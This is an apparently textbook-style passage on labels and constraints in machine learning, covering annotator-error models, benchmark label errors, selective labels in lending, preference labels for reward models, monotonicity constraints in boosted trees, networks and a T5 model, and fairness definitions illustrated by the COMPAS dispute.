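A computer can start with the majority vote as a provisional answer and estimate how often each annotator disagrees with it. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

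Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which the majority loses. Call the two categories positive and negative, and suppose that 20% of the items are positive:

| Annotator | Says "positive" when it is | Says "positive" when it is not | Label for this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Positive |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Positive |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Negative |

The product for "positive" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975, and the product for "negative" is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The item therefore has only an 11% chance of being positive, although two of the three annotators chose that label. The first two often label negative items "positive", and the third rarely labels a positive item "negative".

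Passonneau and Carpenter collected labels for the meanings of 45 English words, using up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. The model gave most sentences a label with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed. The crowd labels cost less than half as much as the conventional ones.

That certainty depends on annotators making errors independently of one another once the true label is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies as the key assumption. Hard items violate it because many people get them wrong in the same way. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) found that the Dawid–Skene method can lose accuracy when its assumptions are wrong, while majority voting is more robust. Neither method would have helped the hospital, because its label was wrong for its purpose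 even if every bill was correct.

### Errors in standard test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked the labels in ten well-known test sets, which researchers often treat as correct. For each test item, they used a model that had not been trained on that item's label to estimate the probability of every class. They flagged items where the model gave another class a higher probability than the recorded one, and in most cases showed each flagged item to five crowd workers. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five accepted it. On average, about half of the flagged labels turned out to be wrong.

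| Test set | Contents | Estimated label errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small images, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small images, 100 classes | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |

The average across all ten was 3.3%. The true figure is probably higher, since nobody checked the items that the models did not flag.

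Correcting the labels in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 did not change how models ranked overall. But larger networks reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones on the mislabeled items. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if the prevalence of mislabeled items in ImageNet rose by just 6%, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. In that case, a builder who compared the two on the original labels would choose ResNet-50, even though it was less accurate.

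### What random flips do to a threshold

The effect of wrong labels on decisions is easiest to calculate if the errors are random. Suppose every label in the clinic's records flips with probability $\rho$, whoever the patient is. A person with a true probability of illness $q$ then has a recorded diagnosis with probability

$$q' = (1-\rho)\,q + \rho\,(1-q) = \rho + (1-2\rho)\,q$$

A model that minimizes a proper loss on these records learns $q'$. With a flip rate of 10%, it learns the following:

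| True probability | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed probability | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A threshold of 0.5 still gives the same decisions, because every patient stays on the same side of it. But with its threshold of 0.05, the clinic would follow up every patient, including those with no chance of being ill, because no observed probability is below 0.10.

If the clinic knows the flip rate, it can raise its threshold to 0.14 or convert the model's output with $q = (q'-\rho)/(1-2\rho)$. A small mistake in the rate still matters at such a low threshold. If the clinic assumes 10% and the true rate is 8%, it will send home people with up to a 7% chance of illness.

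Flipped labels in the test data affect the measured error rate by the same formula, provided the flips are unrelated to the model's mistakes. With 10% of the labels flipped, a perfect model has a measured error rate of 10%, and a model with a true error rate of 5% has a measured rate of 14%. The better model still has the lower measured rate, but testing on more patients does not bring either measured rate closer to the true one.

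Real errors rarely follow this pattern. Northcutt and colleagues found that the errors in their test sets were mostly systematic, and systematic errors can move any threshold. Suppose doctors never diagnose a healthy person by mistake but miss 10% of the ill people in group A and 40% of those in group B. If one person from each group has a true probability of 0.08, their observed probabilities are 0.072 and 0.048, and the clinic follows up only the person from group A. At a threshold of 0.5, the model would miss someone in group B whose true probability is 0.8, because the observed probability is 0.48.

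### Outcomes known only for the people approved

Some labels are missing because of an earlier decision. If a judge doesn't release a defendant, the court can't learn whether that person would have returned for trial, and an employer sees the job performance only of people it hired. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem.

A lender can rarely measure how much it misses by seeing outcomes only for the loans it approves. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, was able to do so because it approved 1,967 applications at random, including many that it would normally have refused. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that 66% of these loans went bad, compared with 39% of the loans the company had approved in its usual way. Few lenders run such an experiment, probably because so many of the loans go bad.

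The random sample let Kozodoi and colleagues check the accuracy of an ordinary test, which uses only accepted applicants. Its AUC estimates were typically off by 0.12 and too optimistic. Including refused applicants in the test reduced this error to 0.01. Nobody knew whether those applicants would have repaid, so the researchers drew each missing label at random, according to the applicant's existing risk score, and averaged over many draws.

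Improving the training helped less. Guessing the labels of a few carefully selected refused applicants and adding them to the training data raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.817. Treating every refused applicant as a bad risk lowered it to 0.668. Another common correction gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble refused ones, but it cannot help with kinds of applicants the lender never accepts. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything that influenced the decision. It proposes learning from cases where experts decide consistently, though this would also copy any mistake the experts share.

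Retraining on accepted cases may never expose the problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which the model accepts only people with one value of a feature, all of whom have the same outcome. Every new round of data matches the model's predictions and contains nothing about anyone else.

The missing labels also limit comparisons between a model and the people it might replace. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from microlending. If a loan officer approved someone the model would refuse, the repayment record shows which decision was right, but there is no such record for someone the officer refused and the model would approve. As in Mansouri's example, the unknown outcomes leave a range of possible results. If applicants whom only the model would approve make up 10% of the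 total, and both kinds of error count equally, the difference between the model's error rate and the officers' could lie anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide.

Differences between loan officers can supply some of the missing labels. An applicant whom a strict officer would refuse may get the loan from a lenient one, which produces a label, though applicants whom every officer refuses still have none. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) works out what builders can learn from these differences.

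### Labels for open-ended answers

A refused loan applicant would have either repaid or defaulted, even if the lender never finds out which, but when someone asks a language model for advice on a difficult letter, there may be no single right answer to record. Builders therefore often collect preferences between two responses and use them for preference tuning. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants rated which of two answers they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Each rating records one person's preference between two particular texts. It doesn't show whether either text was accurate or, unless the person adds a note, the reason for the rating.

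The same person may choose differently later. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons in total after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. They did so in 74% of the comparisons where they had first called one response much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better. These samples are small, but the researchers found the weaker preferences too unreliable to use when testing models.

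Different people also disagree often. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.41. Experts agreed more on law than on the arts (0.50 and 0.35 on a version of kappa for several raters). The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for a model that learns from these labels, but a model could exceed it. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, so always picking the majority's choice would match about 86% of the individual labels.

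In *TaP* (2025), people comparing answers to 300 prompts agreed almost 80% of the time. Some disagreements are only about whether a difference is worth mentioning. When five people judged 120 pairs of answers for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of their disagreements were between one rater calling a tie and another preferring one answer. When two raters both picked an answer, their average kappa was 0.68.

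Agreement also depends on how open the question is. The two annotators in *PairPref* agreed 99% of the time on whether a user's stated preference applied to a situation. When they had to pick all the acceptable replies, they chose exactly the same set in only 62% of situations.

When raters disagree about a scan, a later biopsy might show who was right, but preferences have no such check because the choice is itself the thing being measured. One reader may want a short answer and another a thorough one, and both can report their preferences correctly. The Dawid–Skene model assumes a true answer behind the votes, so it would assign high error rates to people who consistently vote with the minority. The study with 120 pairs began with six raters, and the researchers dropped one who agreed less with the others. That rater may have been careless or may have had different tastes.

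Builders commonly use such choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score $r$. The difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater prefers response A to response B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If raters choose response A over response B 70% of the time, the logarithmic loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. This holds whether every rater wavers between the two responses or 70% of raters always want A and the rest always want B. In the second case, a language model that learns to produce high-scoring responses will give the minority the kind of answer it rejected. The effect may extend beyond the prompts that people compared, since fine-tuning on narrow data can change a model's behavior elsewhere.

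Replacing the raters with language models makes the labels more consistent. In *TaP*, such models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. But models trained on similar text may share preferences and errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that a particular user would make the same choice.

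## Monotonicity constraints

A flexible model trained on past loans may predict a higher risk of default when an applicant's income rises from $48,000 to $52,000, perhaps only because a few borrowers in that range happened to default. A monotonicity constraint prevents this by requiring that the output never falls (or never rises) when a chosen feature increases and the others stay fixed.

Write $x_j$ for the constrained feature and $x_{-j}$ for all the others. If more debt should never lower the predicted risk, the constraint on debt is

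$$f(a, x_{-j}) \le f(b, x_{-j}) \quad \text{whenever } a \le b$$

for every possible value of the other features. For income, the first inequality points the other way. A builder can constrain several features at once. If one applicant is at least as good as another on every constrained feature and identical on the rest, the model can't give the first applicant a higher risk.

### Why lenders want it

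Lenders don't want a score that falls when an applicant earns more or pays off a debt. Under Regulation B, US lenders must also usually notify a refused applicant within 30 days and either give the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, states in *§ 1002.9 Notifications* that telling applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

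The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to match the factors that the lender actually scored. One acceptable way to choose them is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose that more points mean lower risk:

| Factor | This applicant | Average, just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past late payments | 10 | 40 | −30 |
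| Income | 20 | 35 | −15 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 18 | −3 |

The lender would list late payments first and income second. Without a monotonicity constraint, a higher income might have hurt the application, even though an applicant who reads "income" will assume it would have helped.

The rule does not require monotonicity, though. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it must disclose a principal reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. A monotonicity constraint makes accurate reasons easier to believe, but the lender still has to work out which features mattered most, which is harder when the model doesn't assign separate points to each factor.

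The notice rule has survived several recent changes. According to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on refusal notices in May 2025, including one about decisions based on complex algorithms. The regulation itself stayed in force. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes amendments that took effect on July 21, 2026, but they concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs. Rouzer's (2026) *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* reports that two organizations sued over those amendments in October.

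In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced a 2011 letter on how banks should manage their models. It mentions interpretability measures as one way to check whether a model is sound. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. It covers conventional statistical models and other non-generative AI, but excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. It would therefore not cover a language model used to refuse loans, though the bank would still have to give specific reasons for each refusal.

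Colorado will go further from January 1, 2027, when its amended AI law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and to let them correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

### Boosted trees

A boosted tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. If no tree's output rises with income, the sum cannot rise either, so the program can enforce the constraint one tree at a time.

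Take a simplified tree whose leaves predict default rates directly, trained on 400 loans:

| | Small loan | Large loan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income below $40,000 | 4 of 100 defaulted | 36 of 100 defaulted | 20% |
| Income of $40,000 or more | 8 of 100 defaulted | 12 of 100 defaulted | 10% |

The program first considers a split at an income of $40,000. The default rate is 20% below that line and 10% above it, so the constraint allows the split. Next it considers splitting the higher-income group at $90,000. Suppose 12 of the 150 borrowers below $90,000 defaulted (8%) and 8 of the 50 above it (16%). Predicted risk would rise with income, so the program rejects the split, however much it would reduce the loss.

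Checking the income splits alone is not enough. If the program splits both income groups by loan size and uses the observed rates, the predicted risk for a small loan rises from 4% to 8% as income passes $40,000.

The boosting library XGBoost prevents this by bounding the leaf values. After the income split, it takes the midpoint of the two sides' predictions, here 15%. Every later leaf must predict at least 15% on the lower-income side and at most 15% on the higher-income side. The four predictions become 15% and 36% for lower incomes, and 8% and 12% for higher ones.

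Two applicants who differ only in income follow the same path through the tree until a split on income separates them. After that split, the applicant with the lower income gets a value at or above the midpoint, and the other gets a value at or below it. Like the guarantee from deleting a column, this one holds for every possible applicant and needs no test set.

The bound can be stricter than necessary. Borrowers with low incomes and small loans now get a prediction of 15%, although only 4% of them defaulted. A later tree could lower the predictions for all small loans by 5.5 points, to 9.5% for low incomes and 2.5% for high incomes, but the best fit the constraint allows is 6% for both groups. Boosting programs normally add only a fraction of each tree's output, so one crude bound distorts the predictions less than in this example. Another library, LightGBM, also offers slower methods with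 looser bounds.

### Non-negative weights

In a logistic regression, the constraint only fixes the sign of a weight. If the weight on debt is zero or positive, predicted risk never falls as debt rises. In the additive models described earlier, the builder has to keep the feature's curve from changing direction and check any terms the feature shares with others.

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and applies a nonlinear activation function. If every weight is zero or positive and the activation function never decreases, raising an input to the network cannot lower any number in any later layer. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (Cooper, Nadali and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of this and applies the idea to a language model.

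A feature that should lower the output enters with its sign reversed. A feature that may act in either direction can first pass through unrestricted layers of its own. To keep a weight $w$ positive, the builder can train an unrestricted number $v$ and set $w = \ln(1+e^v)$. The constraint then holds throughout training.

Requiring non-negative weights also restricts the shape of the function. With the popular activation function $\max(0,z)$, the function can only bend upward, so each additional $1,000 of debt must add at least as much to the score as the previous $1,000 did, even though real risks often level off. Networks with bounded activation functions avoid this problem and can approximate any continuous monotone function over a limited range of inputs, given enough layers and units.

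### Lattices

A lattice is a table of values with interpolation between them. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues developed a monotone version in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2016). Suppose a lender rescales debt, $a$, and the number of missed payments, $b$, to run from 0 to 1. The lattice stores a value $\theta$ for each of the four corners and computes

$$f(a,b) = (1-a)(1-b)\,\theta_{00} + a(1-b)\,\theta_{10} + (1-a)b\,\theta_{01} + ab\,\theta_{11}$$

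The slope with respect to debt is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = (1-b)(\theta_{10}-\theta_{00}) + b(\theta_{11}-\theta_{01})$$

This is a weighted average of two differences, so it is nonnegative if both differences are. Two linear inequalities therefore guarantee the constraint at infinitely many inputs. If training produces $\theta_{01}$ = 0.30 and $\theta_{11}$ = 0.25, more debt would lower the predicted risk of someone with many missed payments. The program can fix this by moving both values to 0.275, the smallest change that satisfies the inequality.

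The number of corners in a lattice doubles with each added feature and passes one million at 20 features. Practitioners therefore combine many small lattices, each covering a few features. They also often pass each feature through a monotone curve before it enters a lattice, so that the model can fit sharper changes.

### Penalties and certificates

A builder can also leave the network unrestricted and add a penalty for violations to the loss. For a feature that should never lower the output, a common penalty is

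$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\!\left(0,\; -\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x_i)\right)^{2}$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength and the $x_i$ are sample points. The penalty discourages violations but guarantees nothing. Training may accept a small violation in exchange for a better fit, and even a penalty of zero covers only the sampled points. Take the network

$$f(x) = 2\max(0,x) - 3\max(0,x-0.9)$$

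for $x$ between 0 and 1. Its slope is 2 up to 0.9 and −1 after that. If every sample point lies below 0.9, the penalty is zero, but the function still falls at the end of the range.

In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), Liu, Han and colleagues added a check after training. A network with the activation $\max(0,z)$ consists of flat pieces, and its slope depends only on which units are switched on. With one hidden layer, the slope is $\sum_i a_i w_{ij} z_i$, where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from feature $j$ to unit $i$, $a_i$ is the unit's weight in the output, and $z_i$ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. A solver looks for the lowest slope that any allowed input can produce:

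$$\min_{x,\,z}\; \sum_i a_i w_{ij} z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad -M(1-z_i) \le w_i\cdot x + b_i \le M z_i,\;\; z_i \in \{0,1\}$$

Here $M$ is a number large enough that each inequality restricts the solution only when it should. The problem is a mixed-integer linear program, because some of its variables must be whole numbers. If the minimum is zero or more, the network is monotone over the allowed range of inputs. Otherwise, the builder increases $\lambda$, retrains and checks again. In the small example, the solver would find the slope of −1.

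A certified network can use negative weights, so it has more freedom than one with only non-negative weights. But certification has to account for the units' on-off patterns, and 50 units have up to $2^{50}$ of them. Solvers can rule out most patterns without checking each one, though the time needed can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### What the constraint costs in accuracy

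*What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, by the economist Petr Koklev, measured how much monotonicity constraints reduce predictive performance on five public credit datasets, using the boosting libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. For each dataset and library, Koklev trained one model with constraints and one without, using the same training and test cases, features and range of settings. To estimate the uncertainty, Koklev drew 1,000 random resamples of the test cases and compared both models on each one.

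The cost is the relative loss of performance, so a 2% cost would reduce an AUC of 0.800 to 0.784. The table gives the range across the three libraries. A positive Brier cost means a worse score, and a negative cost is an improvement. The last column comes from a separate test in which Koklev deliberately reversed every constraint, using XGBoost only:

| Dataset | Training cases | Features constrained | AUC cost | Brier cost | AUC cost, reversed |
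|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0 to 0.1% | −0.2 to 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Borrowers 90 days behind | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1 to 0.2% | 0.1 to 0.5% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese cardholders | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8 to 1.2% | 0.3 to 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0 to 2.9% | 12.7 to 13.0% | about 4% |
| German bank loans | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5 to 1.1% | −0.7 to 1.9% | 2.5% |

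The constraints barely reduced predictive performance on the two largest datasets. The German results are too uncertain to show whether the constraints helped or hurt, because the test set had only 300 loans. A constraint can improve a model by stopping it from fitting noise, but the only statistically detectable improvement was a 0.2% better Brier score for CatBoost on the LendingClub loans.

On the Polish data, the constrained models ranked companies only slightly worse, but their probabilities were considerably less accurate, so AUC alone can miss much of the loss in performance. Koklev suggests that there were too many constraints for a dataset of that size. Some of the 41 directions may also have been wrong for these companies, since reversing all of them made the AUC loss only about 1.6 times as large. Five datasets are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

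Koklev chose the directions using economic reasoning and earlier research, checked them against the training data, and left doubtful features unconstrained. A lender that chooses constraints less carefully could lose more predictive performance. The reversed test confirms that direction matters, but it flips all the constraints together, so one wrong direction among nine right ones could go unnoticed.

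A model can satisfy a constraint in the wrong direction without reversing the real pattern, because a function that does not depend on a feature satisfies a constraint in either direction. For example, if predicted risk is not allowed to rise with late payments, the model can stop using late payments. The reversed test therefore partly measures how much accuracy the model loses without the constrained features.

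### What the constraint leaves open

The model's builder chooses the direction, and the constraint enforces it even if it is wrong. In the pneumonia data, a doctor could require that asthma never lower the predicted risk of death, which would suit admission decisions but not an insurer's forecasts. Other features have no single direction. Default risk may fall with age and then rise again, so Koklev advises leaving age unconstrained unless the data support a direction.

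The guarantee also applies only when the other features stay fixed or move in a favorable direction. Suppose a model's risk score falls by 0.02 for each additional $1,000 of income and by 0.10 for each year in the current job, so it satisfies both constraints. Someone with six years in a job moves to a new one that pays $5,000 more. The raise lowers the score by 0.10, but the loss of six years raises it by 0.60, so the applicant's risk score rises by 0.50 despite the higher income.

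The constraint also doesn't require an improvement to raise the score by any minimum amount, so an applicant could double their income without any change in the score. The guarantee applies only to a single fixed model. If the lender retrains it between two applications, a person who has improved on every feature may still get a worse score the second time.

### Why text has no agreed order

Loan applications written as paragraphs have no agreed order, unlike incomes, where $60,000 is more than $50,000. A builder could rank one text above another if it contains more evidence that the applicant will repay, but people would disagree about many pairs, and a few words can reverse a comparison. For example, "She earns $60,000" looks better than "She earns $50,000", but adding "until her contract ends in May" to the first sentence can reverse that ranking.

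Text also makes it hard to hold everything else fixed. The lender can change income in a table and leave the other columns alone, but a higher income in a letter may contradict a later sentence about rent or change what the reader infers about the applicant's job.

A builder can still test a language model on pairs of applications that differ in only one number. Such tests may find violations but cannot rule them out for every possible letter. Alternatively, the builder can use a language model to extract named fields, as with the résumés, and pass them to a constrained boosted-tree model. The guarantee then holds for the extracted numbers, but the language model may still extract them incorrectly.

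### A Transformer with monotone layers

Cooper and colleagues tried to build monotonicity into a language model by choosing an order for its internal representations. They used T5-small, which has about 60 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. Like other Transformers, it alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately. Cooper and colleagues constrained only the feed-forward layers.

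The representation of a word is a list of 512 numbers, $h$. A fixed matrix $A$ converts it into scores on a few "semantic axes", such as how severe a described risk is. The constrained layer computes

$$F(h) = h + A^{+} g(Ah)$$

where $g$ is a small network with non-negative weights and $A^{+}$ converts its output back into a change in $h$, with $AA^{+}$ equal to the identity matrix. If $s = Ah$ are the scores before the layer, the scores afterward are $s + g(s)$. Raising any score before the layer therefore cannot lower any score after it.

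Someone has to choose the axes, for example by writing pairs of prompts in which the second is stronger than the first and training a simple classifier to find the direction that separates them. The stronger prompt might describe a drug's side effects as severe. The resulting order depends on who wrote the pairs and what they meant by "stronger".

Cooper and colleagues deliberately left the attention layers free to reverse the order so that the model can handle negation and exceptions. They do not claim that the whole model is monotone, and adding a safety instruction to a prompt is not guaranteed to make the answer more cautious.

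The constrained model was considerably more robust to an attack that replaces a few words in the input, and its summaries of news articles were only slightly worse. The attack uses the model's gradients to choose the replacements, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that the constraint may weaken those gradients. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the attack failing to find damaging words that still exist. Another attack, which looked for a short phrase that would disrupt any input, barely worked on any of the models, so it could not test this explanation. All the tests used summarization, so it is unknown whether the constraint would help a chatbot refuse harmful requests.

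### Whether a preference raises the preferred answer's probability

Monotonicity can also describe how a model responds to its training data. If a builder adds one more comparison where a rater preferred answer $y$ to answer $z$, we might expect the trained model to become more likely to write $y$. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) examines when this holds for direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods. DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It scores each answer by how much more likely the answer has become since training began, and pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's.

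In experiments with six Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, training steps often had the opposite of the expected effect, lowering the preferred answer's score or raising the rejected answer's score.

Bareilles and colleagues prove a weaker property, which they call local pairwise monotonicity. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss, and the builder adds the new comparison with a very small weight $\varepsilon$. The gap between the two scores then changes by approximately

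$$\varepsilon\, k\, v^{\top} H^{-1} v$$

where $k$ is a positive number that depends on the loss, $v$ is the gradient of the gap with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If the loss curves upward in every direction at the minimum and $v$ is not zero, this expression is positive, so the gap grows. The result covers DPO, but real training rarely stops exactly at such a minimum.

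A wider gap does not make the preferred answer more likely. Suppose the probabilities change as follows:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| After | 20% | 10% | 70% |

The preferred and rejected answers used to be equally likely. The preferred answer is now twice as likely as the rejected one, which satisfies the pairwise property, but the model writes it less often than before.

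This can happen because both answers' scores depend on the same parameters. In a model with two parameters, for example, the preferred score might have the gradient (1, 1) and the rejected score the gradient (3, 0). A training step that widens the gap moves the parameters in the direction of the difference between the gradients, (−2, 1). For each unit of step size, the preferred score changes by −2 + 1 = −1 and the rejected score by −6, so the gap grows by 5 even though both scores fall.

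For larger changes to the data, Bareilles and colleagues prove the pairwise property only under convexity conditions, which hold, for example, when scores are linear in the parameters and the loss includes a suitable penalty on them. Language models do not meet these conditions. The researchers consider it highly unlikely that a language model would always raise the preferred answer's own score and lower the rejected one's, even for tiny changes to the data. Their sufficient condition for this requires each diagonal entry of a matrix with a row for every possible answer to be the largest in its row. They also think it unlikely that the preferred answer's probability would always rise.

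They do prove that even the strongest of these properties holds, for changes of any size, when a model has a separate adjustable score for every answer to every prompt and is trained with a suitable loss and penalty. But because such a model shares nothing between answers, it cannot use a comparison to score an answer that nobody has rated.

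## Fairness constraints and how models were trained to meet them

A fairness constraint requires a chosen statistic, such as an error rate, to be nearly equal across groups of people. Without one, a model can satisfy a monotonicity constraint, which limits how its output responds to a feature, and still be wrong about one group far more often than another.

Fairness statistics can conflict, as shown by a dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to score defendants by their risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that if high-risk ratings are equally accurate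 for two groups that reoffend at different rates, some imbalance of the kind ProPublica reported is unavoidable.

### Three definitions from one table

Suppose a similar tool rates 3,000 defendants from each of two groups, and a court later records who reoffended:

| | Group A, low risk | Group A, high risk | Group B, low risk | Group B, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 800 | 700 | 1,680 | 420 |
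| Reoffended | 450 | 1,050 | 270 | 630 |

The 700 and the 420 are false positives, and the 450 and the 270 are false negatives, or misses. Three common definitions of fairness use different parts of this table:

| Definition | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of the group rated high-risk | 58% | 35% |
| Equalized odds | False positive rate (share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk) | 47% | 20% |
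| | and miss rate (share of reoffenders rated low-risk) | 30% | 30% |
| Equal precision | Share of high-risk people who reoffended | 60% | 60% |

The tool has equal precision but violates the other two definitions.

Under demographic parity, a benefit or burden should fall equally on both groups, regardless of any differences between them in the records. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, defend it for cases where the records result from discrimination. Their example is an employment bureau whose clients have favored white men for senior posts. A model that predicted those hiring decisions perfectly would repeat the favoritism.

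In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor when repayment rates differ between the groups. The disagreement is largely about the labels, since a perfect prediction of who repaid a loan is easier to defend than a perfect prediction of whom a biased employer hired.

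"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proposes equalized odds instead of demographic parity. Equalized odds requires a model to have the same false positive and false negative rates in every group. The moral claim is that people who behave the same way should face the same risk of being misjudged. The requirement also shifts the burden of poor predictions from the group to the decision-maker, who can pay for better data. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies only to people with the good outcome, so that applicants who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in every group. Both versions treat the recorded outcome as the truth. Courts usually record arrests, so if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, equal error rates on those records don't guarantee equal error rates on conduct.

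Equal precision, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity, is based on the idea that a rating should mean the same thing whoever receives it. If 60% of people rated high-risk in one group reoffended and 40% in the other, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same rating differently for each group.

### Why the definitions conflict

Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend, and let $n$ be its size. Write $FPR$ for the false positive rate, $FNR$ for the miss rate and $PPV$ for precision. The tool catches $np(1-FNR)$ reoffenders. For every true positive there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ false positives, by the definition of precision. Dividing the number of false positives by the $n(1-p)$ people who did not reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

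$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

In the example, precision is 0.6 and the miss rate is 0.3 in both groups, but the base rates are 50% and 30%. The false positive rates therefore have to be

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5}\cdot\frac{0.4}{0.6}\cdot 0.7 \approx 0.47 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.3}{0.7}\cdot\frac{0.4}{0.6}\cdot 0.7 = 0.20$$

A builder can only choose where the difference appears. Each row below keeps group B as it is and makes two of the three quantities equal:

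| Kept equal | What group A gets | What group B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (60%) and miss rate (30%) | False positive rate of 47% | 20% |
| Precision (60%) and false positive rate (20%) | Miss rate of 70% | 30% |
| Both error rates (20% and 30%) | Precision of 78% | 60% |

In the records ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal precision and equal miss rates, those base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The reported gap was larger, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders, and by the identity a lower miss rate means a higher false positive rate, other things equal.

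These differences matter when a rating carries a penalty. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, people who would not have reoffended serve an average of 3.2 months more in group A than in group B.

Equalized odds also conflicts with demographic parity. The share of a group rated high-risk is $p(1-FNR) + (1-p)FPR$, where $p$ is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, these shares match only when $1-FNR = FPR$, meaning the tool flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate.

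The conflict between equal precision and equalized odds disappears if the base rates are equal, because the identity then gives both groups the same false positive rate. It also disappears with perfect prediction. (A rule with no false positives escapes too, even if it misses some reoffenders, since both false positive rates are then zero.)

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about probabilities instead of yes-or-no ratings. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

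The core of the argument is short. Let $y$ be the average score of reoffenders and $x$ the average score of everyone else. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so $py + (1-p)x = p$, or

$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y)$$

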